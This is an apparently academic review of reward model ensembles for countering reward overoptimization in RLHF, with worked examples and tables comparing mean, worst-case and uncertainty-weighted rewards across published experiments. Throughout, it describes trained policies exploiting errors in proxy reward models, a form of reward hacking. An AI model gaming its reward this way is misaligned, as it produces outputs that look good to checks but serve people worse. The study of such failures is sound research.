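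Buckman and colleagues conclude that uncertainty penalties are strictly better than distance penalties, because any valid bound tighter than the trivial one improves on the distance penalty. They add that the trivial bound was the only one available for neural networks at the time. Their result is for total variation, not KL, and it requires u to be a valid bound on the error, which ensemble variance is not.

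### A worked example

Suppose that a prompt has three possible responses and that an ensemble of three members scores them as follows. Two members badly overrate C.

| Response | Probability under π_ref | Scores | Mean | Variance | UWO reward (λ = 0.5) | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| B | 0.09 | 2.0, 1.8, 2.2 | 2.00 | 0.03 | 1.99 | 2 |
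| C | 0.01 | 4, 3.5, 0 | 2.50 | 3.17 | 0.92 | 0 |

The reference policy has an average true reward of 1.08. As β decreases, training on the mean first shifts probability from A to B, which raises the average true reward, and then from both to C, which lowers it. The average peaks at about 1.28 near β = 0.4 and falls to 0.11 at β = 0.1. No β makes the policy choose B more than 52% of the time, because any β low enough to favor B strongly over A favors C even more.

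UWO ranks C last, so lowering β only shifts probability toward B. At β = 0.1 the true reward is 2.00, the highest possible. The three variances do not lie on a straight line when plotted against the means, so the redundancy condition fails and tuning β cannot reproduce UWO's result.

In this example, comparing UWO with the tuned mean isolates the effect of the penalty. A comparison with a single reward model would also include the effect of averaging, and the result would depend on which member happened to be chosen. A policy trained on member 1 or member 2 alone gets no higher than about 1.09 at any β, while one trained on member 3 alone approaches 2.

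At λ = 0.1, UWO ranks the responses in the same order as the mean, with C first at 2.18 and B second at 2.00, so best-of-n makes the same choices with either. The true reward of best-of-n peaks at 1.52 with 17 samples and falls to 0.73 with 100, whereas at λ = 0.5 it reaches 2.00 with 100. But under KL-regularized training, λ = 0.1 is enough to raise the peak true reward from 1.28 to 1.54, because it cuts C's lead over B from 0.50 to 0.19 and barely changes B's lead over A. An ensemble penalty can therefore achieve a higher true reward than the mean does at any β, without changing the order of any two responses.

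Suppose instead the members had scored B 0.78, 2 and 3.22, and C 1, 2.5 and 4. The means are unchanged, but the variances are now 0, 1 and 1.5, so σ² = μ − 1. At λ = 0.5, UWO gives A, B and C rewards of 1, 1.5 and 1.75. This halves every gap between them, which has the same effect as doubling β. The true reward under UWO therefore still peaks at 1.28, but near β = 0.2 instead of 0.4. WCO would do worse than the mean or UWO on these scores, because it gives B a reward of 0.78 and both A and C a reward of 1.

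### An error that every member shares

We now return to the original scores and add a response D that has a true reward of 0 and a score of 3 from all three members. π_ref produces D with probability 0.001, so we reduce A's probability to 0.899. The table gives the average true reward with and without D.

| β | Mean, without D | UWO, without D | Mean, with D | UWO, with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.17 | 1.20 | 1.16 | 1.19 |
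| 0.5 | 1.26 | 1.41 | 1.23 | 1.36 |
| 0.4 | 1.28 | 1.53 | 1.20 | 1.43 |
| 0.2 | 0.85 | 1.93 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 2.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

D has no variance, so the mean, WCO and UWO all give it a reward of 3, higher than any other response gets. At low β, all three policies produce D almost all the time, and only a stronger KL penalty prevents this. With D present, UWO peaks at about 1.44 near β = 0.36, still above the mean's peak of 1.23, but β = 0.1, which worked very well without D, now does very poorly. In this example, the shared error sets a lower limit on β, and the ensemble penalty helps only above that limit.

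UWO's penalty even makes D more common. At β = 0.2, the policy produces D 41% of the time under the mean and 62% under UWO, because UWO suppresses C and much of C's probability goes to D. UWO has the higher true reward at this β only because some of C's probability also goes to B.

### Good responses that divide the members

C could also get scores of 4, 3.5 and 0 because member 3 is wrong. If C is an unusual but excellent answer with a true reward of 4, and D is left out, training on the mean reaches a true reward of 3.89 at β = 0.1 and approaches 4 as β falls further. UWO with λ = 0.5 still wrongly ranks C below A, so at any β, training on it produces C no more than 1% of the time and reaches a true reward of no more than 2.

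At low β, UWO picks B, which is worth 2, while the mean picks C, which is worth either 0 or 4. The penalty therefore improves the average result only if more than half of such disputed responses are bad. In Zhai and colleagues' summarization runs, the penalty raised the gold reward but lowered the proxy reward. They think the proxy reward may have fallen because the penalty discourages unfamiliar responses, whether good or bad. They also list excessive caution about high-quality responses close to the training distribution as a limitation.

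A variance penalty can also hurt when the reward models do not systematically overrate anything. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, simulated bandits in which the estimated rewards were the true rewards plus Gaussian noise whose variance differed between arms. They measured the probability that a small policy update leaves the policy no better than the reference policy. With 50 arms and a uniform reference policy, this probability was 16.3% for a plain KL-constrained update, 16.9% for UWO with λ = 0.1, and 29.1% with λ = 1. The noise has mean zero on every arm, and a small update responds almost linearly to the scores, so there is no overrating for the penalty to correct. The penalty only moves probability away from noisy arms, whether they are good or bad.

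Banerjee and colleagues prove that if the errors on different arms are uncorrelated, the safest small update changes each arm's probability in proportion to (r − c)/σ², where r is the arm's estimated reward, σ² is the variance of that estimate, and c is a variance-weighted average of the estimates. The update divides by the variance instead of subtracting it, so a noisy arm's probability changes less in either direction. This update reduced the risk to 5.5%.

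A KL-constrained update is as safe as the safest possible update only if both move the policy in the same direction. For a single prompt, this happens when σ² is inversely proportional to π_ref, so that a response ten times as rare has ten times the variance. Using the variances then can't make the update any safer than the KL constraint already does. This condition differs from the redundancy condition, which concerns UWO rather than the safest possible update.

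### Disagreement in real ensembles

Published measurements do not show how often the redundancy condition holds. Gleave and Irving found that the rank correlation between ensemble disagreement and error rose from 0.25 with 3 members to 0.36 with 42, but this does not show how disagreement relates to reward or KL. They also measured it on summaries from an existing dataset, so it may not hold for responses from a heavily optimized policy.

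Zhai and colleagues trained an ensemble of low-rank adapters on a shared model and plotted its average disagreement against the policy's KL during training. Disagreement rose quickly between a KL of 0 and 50, which made it hard to tell good responses from those of overoptimized policies, whose KL was roughly 50 to 100. When they added a training term that encouraged the adapters to differ, disagreement rose more gradually.

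Such a curve averages over all responses, so it cannot show whether the penalty is redundant. In the worked example, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.1 while training on the mean raises the average variance from 0.57 to 2.99 with the original scores, where UWO helps greatly, and from 0.72 to 1.47 with the modified scores, where UWO is redundant. The rise in variance that Coste and colleagues observed during PPO could likewise have occurred whether or not UWO was redundant.

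A high correlation between mean and variance does not prove redundancy either. For the original three responses, the correlation is 0.76 because C has both the highest mean and the highest variance. UWO relies on deviation from the straight line, and B deviates because it has a high mean but almost no variance.

Banerjee and colleagues also compared plain PPO with UWO at the same trust-region radius, which limits how far training may move the policy. A hard limit on KL removes the effect of the reward's scale, so if UWO is redundant, it should produce the same policy as optimizing the mean reward. They fine-tuned a 1.4-billion- and a 7-billion-parameter model and measured how often each ended up below the reference policy in gold reward. For the smaller model, this rose from 15.5% at the tightest radius to 37.8% at the loosest with plain PPO, and from 15.7% to 37.2% with UWO. For the larger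 model, it rose from 27.7% to 64.3% with plain PPO and from 26.7% to 62.3% with UWO.

These near-ties would occur if the penalty were redundant, but also if it were too small to matter. The second explanation is plausible because λ was only 0.1. In their ten-member ensemble, scores ran from 1 to 20, and the variance of the gap between two responses averaged between 0.09 and 2.37, depending on the dataset. Multiplying that variance by 0.1 gives at most about a quarter of a point. When they instead divided each centered reward by its variance, the larger model fell below the reference policy only 4.7% to 7.0% of the time. The ensemble's disagreement therefore seems to have contained useful information that UWO with λ = 0.1 did not use.

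### Measuring which case applies

A direct test of whether the ensemble penalty is redundant with a stronger KL penalty needs several responses to each prompt, with every ensemble member scoring every response. The responses should come from the reference policy and from policies trained on the ensemble's mean reward at several values of β, because the reference policy alone seldom produces the responses that overoptimization makes more likely.

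Before computing variances, one should remove the members' offsets by subtracting each member's average score for the prompt. *RewardUQ* warns that offsets can otherwise inflate the standard deviation, and the effect can be very large. On reasoning prompts, Banerjee and colleagues found an average variance of 4.71 for the preferred response's score but only 0.09 for the gap between the preferred and rejected responses' scores. If the members' errors on the two responses had been independent, the variance of the gap would have been the sum of the two scores' variances, which is at least 4.71. The policy should train on the same aligned scores, or the test will measure a different penalty from the one in use.

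The next step is to fit σ² = aμ + c(x) + e, with one slope a for all prompts and an intercept c(x) for each. The residual e is the part of the variance that no choice of β can reproduce. Relative to training on the mean at β′, UWO multiplies each response's probability by exp(−λe/β), apart from normalization. If |λe/β| is much smaller than 1 for nearly all responses that either policy produces, the two policies are practically the same. This requirement is strict at low β. With λ = 0.1 and β = 0.01, values that Coste and colleagues used for PPO, a residual of 0.1 changes the odds by a factor of 2.7.

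A large residual shows that the penalty differs from any KL penalty, but it doesn't show that the penalty helps. With five members, the variance estimate is so noisy that e may be mostly noise. One can test for this by training a second ensemble with new seeds and correlating the two sets of residuals. If the correlation is near zero, the penalty is adding random noise to the rewards.

The next test uses pairs of responses that UWO and the mean rank in opposite orders. People or a gold reward model judge which response in each pair is better, so the test needs no policy training beyond what produced the samples. If the judges usually prefer the response UWO ranks higher, the ensemble's disagreement reflects errors that only some members make. If they usually prefer the one the mean ranks higher, the penalty is suppressing good responses. The pairs should include responses from low-β policies,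 because the penalty may improve the ranking of familiar responses and worsen the ranking of unusual ones, or the reverse.

The ensemble's variance does not reveal errors that all its members share, so finding them requires a separate check. The check involves training a policy with the ensemble penalty at a low β and having people judge the responses that receive a high mean reward with low variance. A gold reward model that started from the same pretrained model as the ensemble may share these errors and miss them.

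The table lists what to expect in each of the four cases.

| Case | Residual variance | Judgments of reordered pairs | Gold reward of UWO at equal KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors that only some members make | Large, similar in a new ensemble | Favor UWO | Higher than for the mean |
| Disagreement that tracks reward or log-ratio | Near zero | Few or no such pairs | Same as for the mean |
| Errors that all members share | No warning about the bad responses | The bad responses stay on top | Falls at low β for both |
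| Good responses that divide the members | Large, similar in a new ensemble | Favor the mean | Lower than for the mean |

The last column requires training runs with UWO and with the mean, each at several values of β. Comparing them at equal β would be misleading, because a redundant penalty still changes the policy and can look like an improvement if β is too low. Plotting gold reward against KL avoids this problem. If the penalty is redundant, the optimal policies for both rewards lie on the same curve, and UWO reaches each point at a smaller β. A real ensemble will probably show a mixture of the four cases, and a gain on some prompts can hide a loss on others, so it helps to plot separate curves for different kinds of prompts.

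## The KL sweep of Coste and colleagues

Coste and colleagues say they were the first to use reward model ensembles to counter overoptimization in language models. They trained policies with ensembles and with single reward models, using several values of the KL coefficient β for each. Such a sweep can show whether an ensemble rule beats a single model at that model's best β, or only matches that result with a smaller β.

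### Models, data and baseline

The experiment repeats Gao and colleagues' gold-reward setup with open models. The policy is a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. After fine-tuning on 10,000 demonstrations, it generated two responses to each of 46,000 instructions. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences served as the gold model and labeled the better response in each pair. Coste and colleagues made two versions of these labels, one clean and one with 25% flipped.

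The proxy reward models are also Pythia models, with 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters, and their accuracy on held-out comparisons was between 60% and 75%. Each ensemble has five members that differ only in their seeds, and most results use the 44-million-parameter size. Best-of-n used up to 12,500 samples for each of 1,000 prompts and took about 700 GPU-hours. PPO ran for 3,000 steps.

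For the baseline, Coste and colleagues optimized against each of the five ensemble members separately and averaged the outcomes, which differed a good deal between members. In best-of-n, the member with the worst validation loss did not overoptimize, while others with better losses did. Someone with a single reward model can't tell from its validation loss how robust it is, so the average is a reasonable estimate of what they would get.

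### Gains in best-of-n

At 12,500 samples, the mean, WCO and UWO all improved on the single models' average gold reward, by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, using the mean led to overoptimization as the number of samples grew, but using WCO or UWO did not.

These percentages depend on the zero point of the gold model's scale, which preference data do not determine. If the single models averaged 0.4 and an ensemble 0.7, the gain would be 75%. Adding 1 to every gold score would change no preference but would reduce the gain to 21%. Win rates avoid this problem. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which an ensemble's response got a higher gold reward than a single model's, averaged over the five single models. UWO used λ = 0.5.

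| Method, proxy size, label noise | Mean | WCO | UWO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, 44M, none | 54.9 | 57.1 | 57.2 |
| Best-of-n, 44M, 25% | 57.8 | 58.3 | 58.2 |
| Best-of-n, 7M, 25% | 57.7 | 58.8 | 61.3 |
| Best-of-n, 1.3B, 25% | 72.3 | 71.2 | 73.8 |
| PPO, 44M, none | 58.1 | 59.4 | 60.2 |
| PPO, 44M, 25% | 60.2 | 62.2 | 63.0 |
| PPO, 7M, 25% | 50.8 | 57.9 | 59.0 |
| PPO, 1.3B, 25% | 56.2 | 62.9 | 63.1 |

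The 75% gain for the 44-million-parameter models thus corresponds to winning on about 58% of prompts, where 50% would be a tie.

Tuning best-of-n means choosing n, so comparing every method at 12,500 samples leaves the single models untuned. With noisy labels they overoptimize, so stopping at a smaller n would recover part of the gap and take less compute. With clean labels, Coste and colleagues found overoptimization hard to observe even at the largest n. The 30% gain there probably comes from ranking candidates better, since there was little decline to prevent.

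### PPO with a small and a large β

Without a KL penalty, WCO and UWO finished PPO with a higher gold reward than the mean or the single models, but some overoptimization remained. A penalty of β = 0.01 eliminated it without notably reducing gold reward. A single reward model needed β = 0.2 to eliminate overoptimization, and its final gold reward was then much lower.

WCO overoptimizes, although Coste and colleagues argue that it cannot as long as at least one member does not overrate the true reward. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) repeats the argument. All five members may have overrated some responses, but the argument also has a gap. Suppose one response has a true reward of 5 and a lowest score of 1, while another has a true reward of 3 and a lowest score of 2. Neither lowest score exceeds the true reward, yet WCO prefers the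 second response, so training raises the proxy reward while the true reward falls. The condition only ensures that the true reward never drops below the WCO reward.

The twentyfold difference in β reflects how strong a penalty each method needs before its gold reward stops falling, not how much the ensemble helps. A policy that never leaves π_ref also avoids overoptimization, so the tuned KL baseline should use the β with the highest final gold reward. With noisy labels, that was 0.01 for the single models, the same value as for WCO and UWO. The single models overoptimized at 0.01 but still finished with a higher gold reward than at 0.2. With clean labels, 0.01 was best for all four methods.

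The PPO win rates for the 44-million-parameter models therefore compare the ensembles with a single model at its own best β. With noisy labels, WCO and UWO won on 62% and 63% of prompts. If they had only rescaled a single model's rewards, their best result would have equaled that model's best. The ensembles therefore provided a gain that tuning β for a single model did not, though part of it may come from averaging five models rather than from conservative aggregation.

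Isolating the variance penalty's effect requires comparing UWO with the mean at the mean's best β, which was 0.1 with noisy labels. At that β, the mean's win rate was 60.2%, compared with 63.0% for UWO at β = 0.01. A redundant penalty with λa = 0.9 would also make the best β ten times smaller, and it would leave the gold reward unchanged. Most of the penalty's effect relative to the mean could therefore be to lower the best β. The remaining difference of about 3 points is weak evidence of any further effect, because it comes from only three PPO seeds per method.

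Coste and colleagues also compared final gold rewards across the sweep with noisy labels. WCO and UWO matched or beat the single-model average at every β, and their lead was clearest at small β. This is expected, because a strong penalty keeps every policy close to π_ref whichever reward it trains on.

### Disagreement during training

During PPO, Coste and colleagues tracked the variance between the five members' scores for the policy's responses. With clean labels, the variance started low and nearly tripled when the policy trained on the mean, but rose only a little under UWO. With noisy labels, it started much higher and grew by about 2.5 times under the mean, but by only about 20% under UWO with λ = 0.1. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 reduced the final variance slightly.

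They see this as a hint that a policy trained on the mean exploits whichever member overrates a response, and that UWO prevents it. The curves fit that explanation, but UWO subtracts the variance from the reward, so PPO should keep the variance low even if this doesn't improve quality. A larger β might also have kept the variance low for the mean. Plotting the mean at β = 0.1, its best value with noisy labels, would show how much of the difference remains.

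Low disagreement also doesn't make a response correct. When asked for the closest airport to Seattle, a PPO policy trained on a single reward model produced a long answer that repeatedly called the airport a major hub. The WCO and UWO policies repeated themselves less, but they placed Seattle-Tacoma International Airport 43 miles away and 70 miles east of the city, respectively. It is less than 15 miles south of downtown. In an analogy for cloud computing, the UWO policy still used the phrase "access the data quickly and easily" four times in one paragraph. Coste and colleagues judge the WCO and UWO answers to be strong. Two prompts are too few to show how common such faults are, but five similar reward models could easily all miss errors like these.

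### Larger reward models and more data

Gao and colleagues had found that larger reward models and more comparisons reduce overoptimization, so an ensemble might help only by making up for a small proxy. Coste and colleagues varied the proxy size with the data fixed, and the amount of data with the proxy fixed at 44 million parameters. Ensembles still raised the gold reward in both cases, and Coste and colleagues describe this gain as orthogonal to the gain from scale. The win rates agree with this over the range tested. With 1.3-billion-parameter proxies, almost as large as the policy, WCO and UWO won on about 63% of prompts in PPO, compared with 58% to 59% with 7-million-parameter proxies. The advantage also persisted with 35% of the labels flipped.

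Coste and colleagues argue that ensembles are practical because a larger reward model requires a larger pretrained model, while an ensemble only requires fine-tuning the same one several times. However, a five-member ensemble must also compute five scores for every response during training. In comparisons at a given proxy size, the ensemble has five times as many reward model parameters as the baseline. Five 7-million-parameter models have fewer parameters in total than one 44-million-parameter model, so comparing those two would be closer to an equal budget.

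### How well the sweep tuned the baseline

Coste and colleagues chose β by the gold reward after exactly 3,000 steps, so their result depends on that length of training. At its best β, the single model was past its peak by then, and an earlier checkpoint would have scored higher. If Gao and colleagues are right that a KL penalty acts like early stopping, the baseline should also include a well-chosen checkpoint. Coste and colleagues extended the runs with noisy labels and β = 0.01 to 10,000 steps, and the ensembles' gold reward stayed stable. They conclude that ensembles remove the need for early stopping, which would be useful because in practice nobody has a gold model to show when to stop. But β = 0.01 was the single model's best value for 3,000 steps. The best value for 10,000 steps is probably larger, so the gap at that point isn't measured against a tuned baseline.

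A fixed training length can also hide differences between methods. Policies trained against the 1.3-billion-parameter reward models changed more slowly, and the ensembles' advantage over single reward models was clearer after 6,000 steps than after 3,000.

The main PPO comparison averages three seeds. The other PPO plots use one seed because Coste and colleagues saw little variation between runs, though their single-model results still average over five reward models. With one run per setting, chance may decide which β looks best when the scores are close. With noisy labels, the best β for the ensemble mean was ten times that for a single model, which is odd because averaging makes the reward more reliable. Chance could explain this result. UWO also had a second setting to tune, λ.

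Eisenstein and colleagues object to how the experiment relates reward to KL. Coste and colleagues recorded both during a training run, so each point on their PPO curves is a policy partway through training. At a given KL, the policy with the highest proxy reward has the form π_ref·exp(r/β), and a policy that reaches the same KL partway through training may have a lower proxy reward. Longer training with a larger β could find a better policy at that KL. How much this matters for gold reward is less clear, because in Gao and colleagues' runs the penalty changed the proxy reward at a given KL but not the gold reward.

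The KL values are approximate. For PPO, Coste and colleagues averaged half the square of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's outputs, because a plain average of the log-ratio is noisy and can be negative. The two averages agree only when the policies are close. If the formula is applied to whole responses, a value of 150, where they cut off most plots, corresponds to a true divergence of at most √300, or about 17 nats. Readers can use the KL values to roughly order policies within one plot, but cannot compare them with those in other papers.

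### A sweep closer to convergence

Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy at each β for 20,000 steps, roughly to convergence. They scored each policy's last checkpoint with a larger reward model trained on the same human preference data as the smaller reward models used in training, so it may share some of their errors. The table shows results on dialogues with a helpful assistant, using 770-million-parameter reward models. The ensemble has five members with different fine-tuning seeds, as in the experiment of Coste and colleagues, and its reward is the mean of the members' rewards minus their standard deviation.

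| β | Single model | Ensemble | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 1.511 | 2.188 | 0.677 |
| 0.05 | 1.834 | 1.978 | 0.144 |
| 0.1 | 1.478 | 1.525 | 0.047 |
| 0.15 | 1.194 | 1.207 | 0.013 |
| 0.2 | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.010 |
| 0.3 | 0.661 | 0.667 | 0.006 |

At β = 0.025, the ensemble scores 0.677 higher than the single model. Doubling the single model's β to 0.05 raises its score by 0.323, which closes almost half of the gap. The remaining 0.354 is the ensemble's lead when each method uses its best β in the sweep, and it includes any gain from averaging alone. At β = 0.1 and above, the choice of reward hardly affects the score.

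The same ensemble rule's best score was also higher than the single model's in the other five combinations of task (dialogue or Reddit summaries) and reward model size, sometimes by as little as 0.04. Its best β was equal to the single model's or two to three times smaller. In four of the six cases, its best β was the lowest in the sweep, so the true difference may be larger.

Eisenstein and colleagues are nevertheless more pessimistic than Coste and colleagues about whether ensembles can eliminate overoptimization. With 220-million-parameter reward models on the dialogue task, the ensemble scored 1.585 at β = 0.05 but only 0.240 at β = 0.025. Halving β from the ensemble's best value therefore left it far behind a single model with a well-chosen KL penalty, which scored 1.432 at β = 0.1.

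## How much comes from averaging, diversity and conservatism

An ensemble can outperform a single reward model because it averages several scores, because its members differ, or because it combines their scores conservatively. Eisenstein and colleagues tested enough kinds of ensemble, each at several values of β, to estimate these effects separately.

### Five pretraining runs, five fine-tuning runs

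Gleave and Irving had suggested pretraining several smaller models instead of one large one to make ensemble members differ more. Eisenstein and colleagues did this with T5, a family of language models from Google. They pretrained five models at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of web text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times for each task.

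A finetune ensemble consists of five reward models from the same pretraining run, while those in a pretrain ensemble each come from a different one.

The three tasks were answering as a helpful assistant, summarizing Reddit posts (TL;DR), and summarizing news articles (XSum/NLI). In XSum/NLI, the reward model scores only whether the summary is factually consistent with the article. PPO trained a new policy for each reward and each β.

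The main evaluator was T5-XXL, a larger T5 reward model. It was right on 79.5% of held-out TL;DR comparisons, compared with 71.4% for the 3-billion-parameter models. On the assistant task, the figures were 71.5% and 69.2%, so the evaluator was hardly more accurate there than the models it was evaluating.

### Splitting the gain

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, divide each member's error into a part that all members share and a part specific to that member. For the T5 models, one can divide the specific part again, into error from the pretraining run and error from the fine-tuning run. If the three parts are independent and have variances C, P and F, the error of the mean score has these variances:

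- single model: C + P + F
- finetune ensemble of five: C + P + F/5
- pretrain ensemble of five: C + P/5 + F/5

Moving from a single model to a finetune ensemble shows the benefit of averaging, and moving from a finetune ensemble to a pretrain ensemble shows the benefit of more diverse members. Replacing the mean with the mean minus the standard deviation shows what conservatism adds. The table gives each method's T5-XXL score at its best β, with β in parentheses.

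| Task, reward model size | Single model | Finetune, mean | Pretrain, mean | Pretrain, mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant, 220M | 1.432 (0.1) | 1.503 (0.05) | 1.750 (0.05) | 1.696 (0.05) |
| Assistant, 770M | 1.834 (0.05) | 2.204 (0.025) | 2.293 (0.025) | 2.293 (0.025) |
| Assistant, 3B | 2.321 (0.025) | 2.562 (0.01) | 2.651 (0.01) | 2.688 (0.01) |
| TL;DR, 220M | −0.397 (0.1) | −0.389 (0.1) | −0.343 (0.03) | −0.250 (0.03) |
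| TL;DR, 770M | 1.511 (0.03) | 1.659 (0.03) | 2.037 (0.01) | 2.019 (0.01) |
| TL;DR, 3B | 1.728 (0.01) | 2.356 (0.01) | 2.366 (0.01) | 2.398 (0.01) |

Subtracting each column from the next gives the three contributions. The last column of the following table shows how the same conservative rule affects finetune ensembles.

| Task, reward model size | Averaging | Diversity | Conservatism (pretrain) | Conservatism (finetune) |
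|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant, 220M | 0.071 | 0.247 | −0.054 | 0.082 |
| Assistant, 770M | 0.370 | 0.089 | 0.000 | −0.016 |
| Assistant, 3B | 0.241 | 0.089 | 0.037 | −0.084 |
| TL;DR, 220M | 0.008 | 0.046 | 0.093 | 0.030 |
| TL;DR, 770M | 0.148 | 0.378 | −0.018 | −0.080 |
| TL;DR, 3B | 0.628 | 0.010 | 0.032 | −0.185 |
| Average | 0.244 | 0.143 | 0.015 | −0.042 |

On average, the conservative pretrain ensemble beats the single model by 0.40. Averaging contributes 0.24 of this gain, diversity 0.14, and conservatism less than 0.02, or about 4% of the total. These averages are rough because each task's evaluator has its own scale.

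The relative contributions of averaging and diversity vary a lot. On TL;DR, different pretraining seeds add 0.378 at 770 million parameters but only 0.010 at 3 billion, where the finetune ensemble alone gained 0.628. Perhaps fine-tuning seeds make more difference in larger models. Two reward models from the same pretraining run agreed on the best of 16 summaries 70% of the time at 220 million parameters and 57% at 3 billion.

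Conservatism contributes the most in only one row, TL;DR with the smallest reward models, where it also helped finetune ensembles. The smallest reward models were the least accurate in the study, right on 65.8% of held-out comparisons, and Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that high variance may be a bigger problem in this setting.

In the other rows, noise could explain the effect of conservatism. The PPO tables have no error bars, but comparing the median with the mean gives a rough estimate of the noise, since neither penalizes disagreement. Replacing the mean with the median in the pretrain ensembles changed the best score by between −0.088 and 0.090, while conservatism changed it by between −0.054 and 0.093.

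With finetune ensembles, the conservative rule lowered the best score at both larger sizes, but this doesn't prove that the rule does harm. At 3 billion parameters, the plain mean scored higher in 11 of the 12 combinations of task and β, as would happen if subtracting the standard deviation acted like a slightly stronger KL penalty. The best β for these ensembles was 0.01, the lowest in the sweep, so the conservative rule might have matched the mean at a lower β. Two methods with the same β can have different KL, and the tables list only β. The rule's weight on the standard deviation was also fixed at 1, and a tuned weight might do better.

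If conservatism prevents overoptimization, it should help most at low β, where overoptimization is worst. With the smallest reward models on the assistant task at β = 0.025, the conservative rule raised the finetune ensemble's score from 0.041 to 0.240 but lowered the pretrain ensemble's from 1.220 to 0.636.

### Where the choice of reward stops mattering

Eisenstein and colleagues ran PPO with seven kinds of reward: a single model, and the mean, the median and the mean minus standard deviation for each of the two types of ensemble. The table gives the lowest and highest of the seven scores at β = 0.3 and at the lowest β in each sweep.

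| Task, reward model size | β = 0.3 | Lowest β |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant, 220M | 0.636 to 0.680 | −0.349 to 1.220 |
| Assistant, 770M | 0.643 to 0.699 | 1.511 to 2.383 |
| Assistant, 3B | 0.732 to 0.764 | 2.245 to 2.688 |
| TL;DR, 220M | −0.789 to −0.767 | −1.939 to −0.817 |
| TL;DR, 770M | −0.409 to −0.357 | 1.429 to 2.037 |
| TL;DR, 3B | −0.309 to −0.217 | 1.728 to 2.431 |

At β = 0.3, the policy stays so close to π_ref that all seven rewards produce nearly the same score. The widest gap is 0.092, about as large as the biggest gain from conservatism in the earlier table. At the lowest β, the gaps range from 0.44 to 1.57, so an ensemble tested only there would look much better than it does against a tuned baseline.

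Tuning β can matter far more than the ensemble. With a single 220-million-parameter reward model on the assistant task, raising β from 0.025 to 0.1 improves the score by 1.78. Averaging, diversity and conservatism together then add 0.26.

A single larger reward model can also outperform an ensemble of smaller ones. When each is used at its best β, a single 770-million-parameter model beats every ensemble of five 220-million-parameter models on both tasks, although each ensemble has more parameters in total. At the next size up, the mean of a 770-million-parameter pretrain ensemble scores slightly below a single 3-billion-parameter model on the assistant task (2.293 against 2.321) but well above it on TL;DR (2.037 against 1.728).

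### Best-of-n without the problem of unequal KL

Best-of-n compares the rules more cleanly because every rule chooses from the same number of candidates and so has the same upper bound on KL. A rule also can't gain or lose merely by rescaling the rewards. Eisenstein and colleagues used 64 candidates for TL;DR and 32 for the assistant task, and scored the chosen responses with T5-XXL.

| Task, reward model size | Single model | Finetune, mean | Finetune, minimum | Pretrain, mean | Pretrain, mean minus standard deviation | Pretrain, minimum |
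|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 220M | −0.244 | −0.220 | −0.177 | −0.130 | −0.086 | −0.086 |
| TL;DR, 770M | 0.280 | 0.342 | 0.348 | 0.549 | 0.513 | 0.475 |
| TL;DR, 3B | 0.585 | 0.695 | 0.638 | 0.831 | 0.781 | 0.735 |
| Assistant, 220M | 0.600 | 0.635 | 0.604 | 0.691 | 0.661 | 0.624 |
| Assistant, 770M | 0.730 | 0.778 | 0.738 | 0.847 | 0.802 | 0.770 |
| Assistant, 3B | 0.811 | 0.884 | 0.814 | 0.932 | 0.876 | 0.858 |

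The minimum scores lower than the mean in nine of twelve comparisons. With finetune ensembles on the assistant task, the minimum scores at most 0.008 above a single model, while the mean scores up to 0.073 above it. For pretrain ensembles, subtracting the standard deviation raises the score only on TL;DR with the smallest models and lowers it in the other five rows.

Across the six rows, averaging adds a mean of 0.06 and diversity a mean of 0.10, so diversity contributes more here, unlike under PPO. However, best-of-n with 64 candidates optimizes only mildly, with a KL of at most 3.2 nats. Conservatism might help more under stronger optimization, as it did with noisy labels when Coste and colleagues ran best-of-n with up to 12,500 candidates.

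Afrin and Shihab ran a similar test in which a program, rather than a learned evaluator, checked the answers. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 grade-school math problems, and five reward models scored them. Selecting by the mean score gave a correct answer for 12 problems, selecting by the minimum or with an uncertainty penalty gave 13 each, and the best single model gave 9. None of the differences from the mean is statistically reliable. The ensemble did beat the average of the five single models by 2.8 percentage points in correct answers, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. Only 3% of the small model's answers were correct, so the test is weak evidence about stronger policies.

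### Why pretraining seeds add diversity

Eisenstein and colleagues also measured how reward models score summaries chosen by other reward models, from the same pretraining run or different ones. On TL;DR, with 3-billion-parameter reward models, an average summary from the reference policy scored 0.673. The best of 64 summaries scored 2.881 under the model used to choose it, 2.631 under other models from the same pretraining run, and 2.349 under models from different runs.

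The measured overrating is thus 0.532 points when the comparison is with a different pretraining run, but only 0.250 when it is with a different fine-tuning run. The members of a finetune ensemble share the remaining 0.282 points of error, so averaging their scores cannot remove it and it cannot be detected from their disagreement. At 220 million parameters, comparison with a different fine-tuning run detects an even smaller share of the overrating, 0.077 of 0.283 points.

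Changing the pretrained model may add more diversity than changing its seed. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma with identical preference data and settings. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, Llama-based models tended to favor words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while Gemma-based models tended to favor words about relationships, such as "love". The difference persisted surprisingly well as they added preference data. But preferring "love" to "freedom" is hardly an error, so penalizing this kind of disagreement would mostly discourage responses that people with different reasonable values would rate differently.

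### What a second evaluator found

T5-XXL learned from the same preferences as the reward models used in training, so it may reward the same faults. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) documents a similar problem with language models used as judges. They mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have made the same mistake, and they tend to overrate less accurate models, especially those from their own family.

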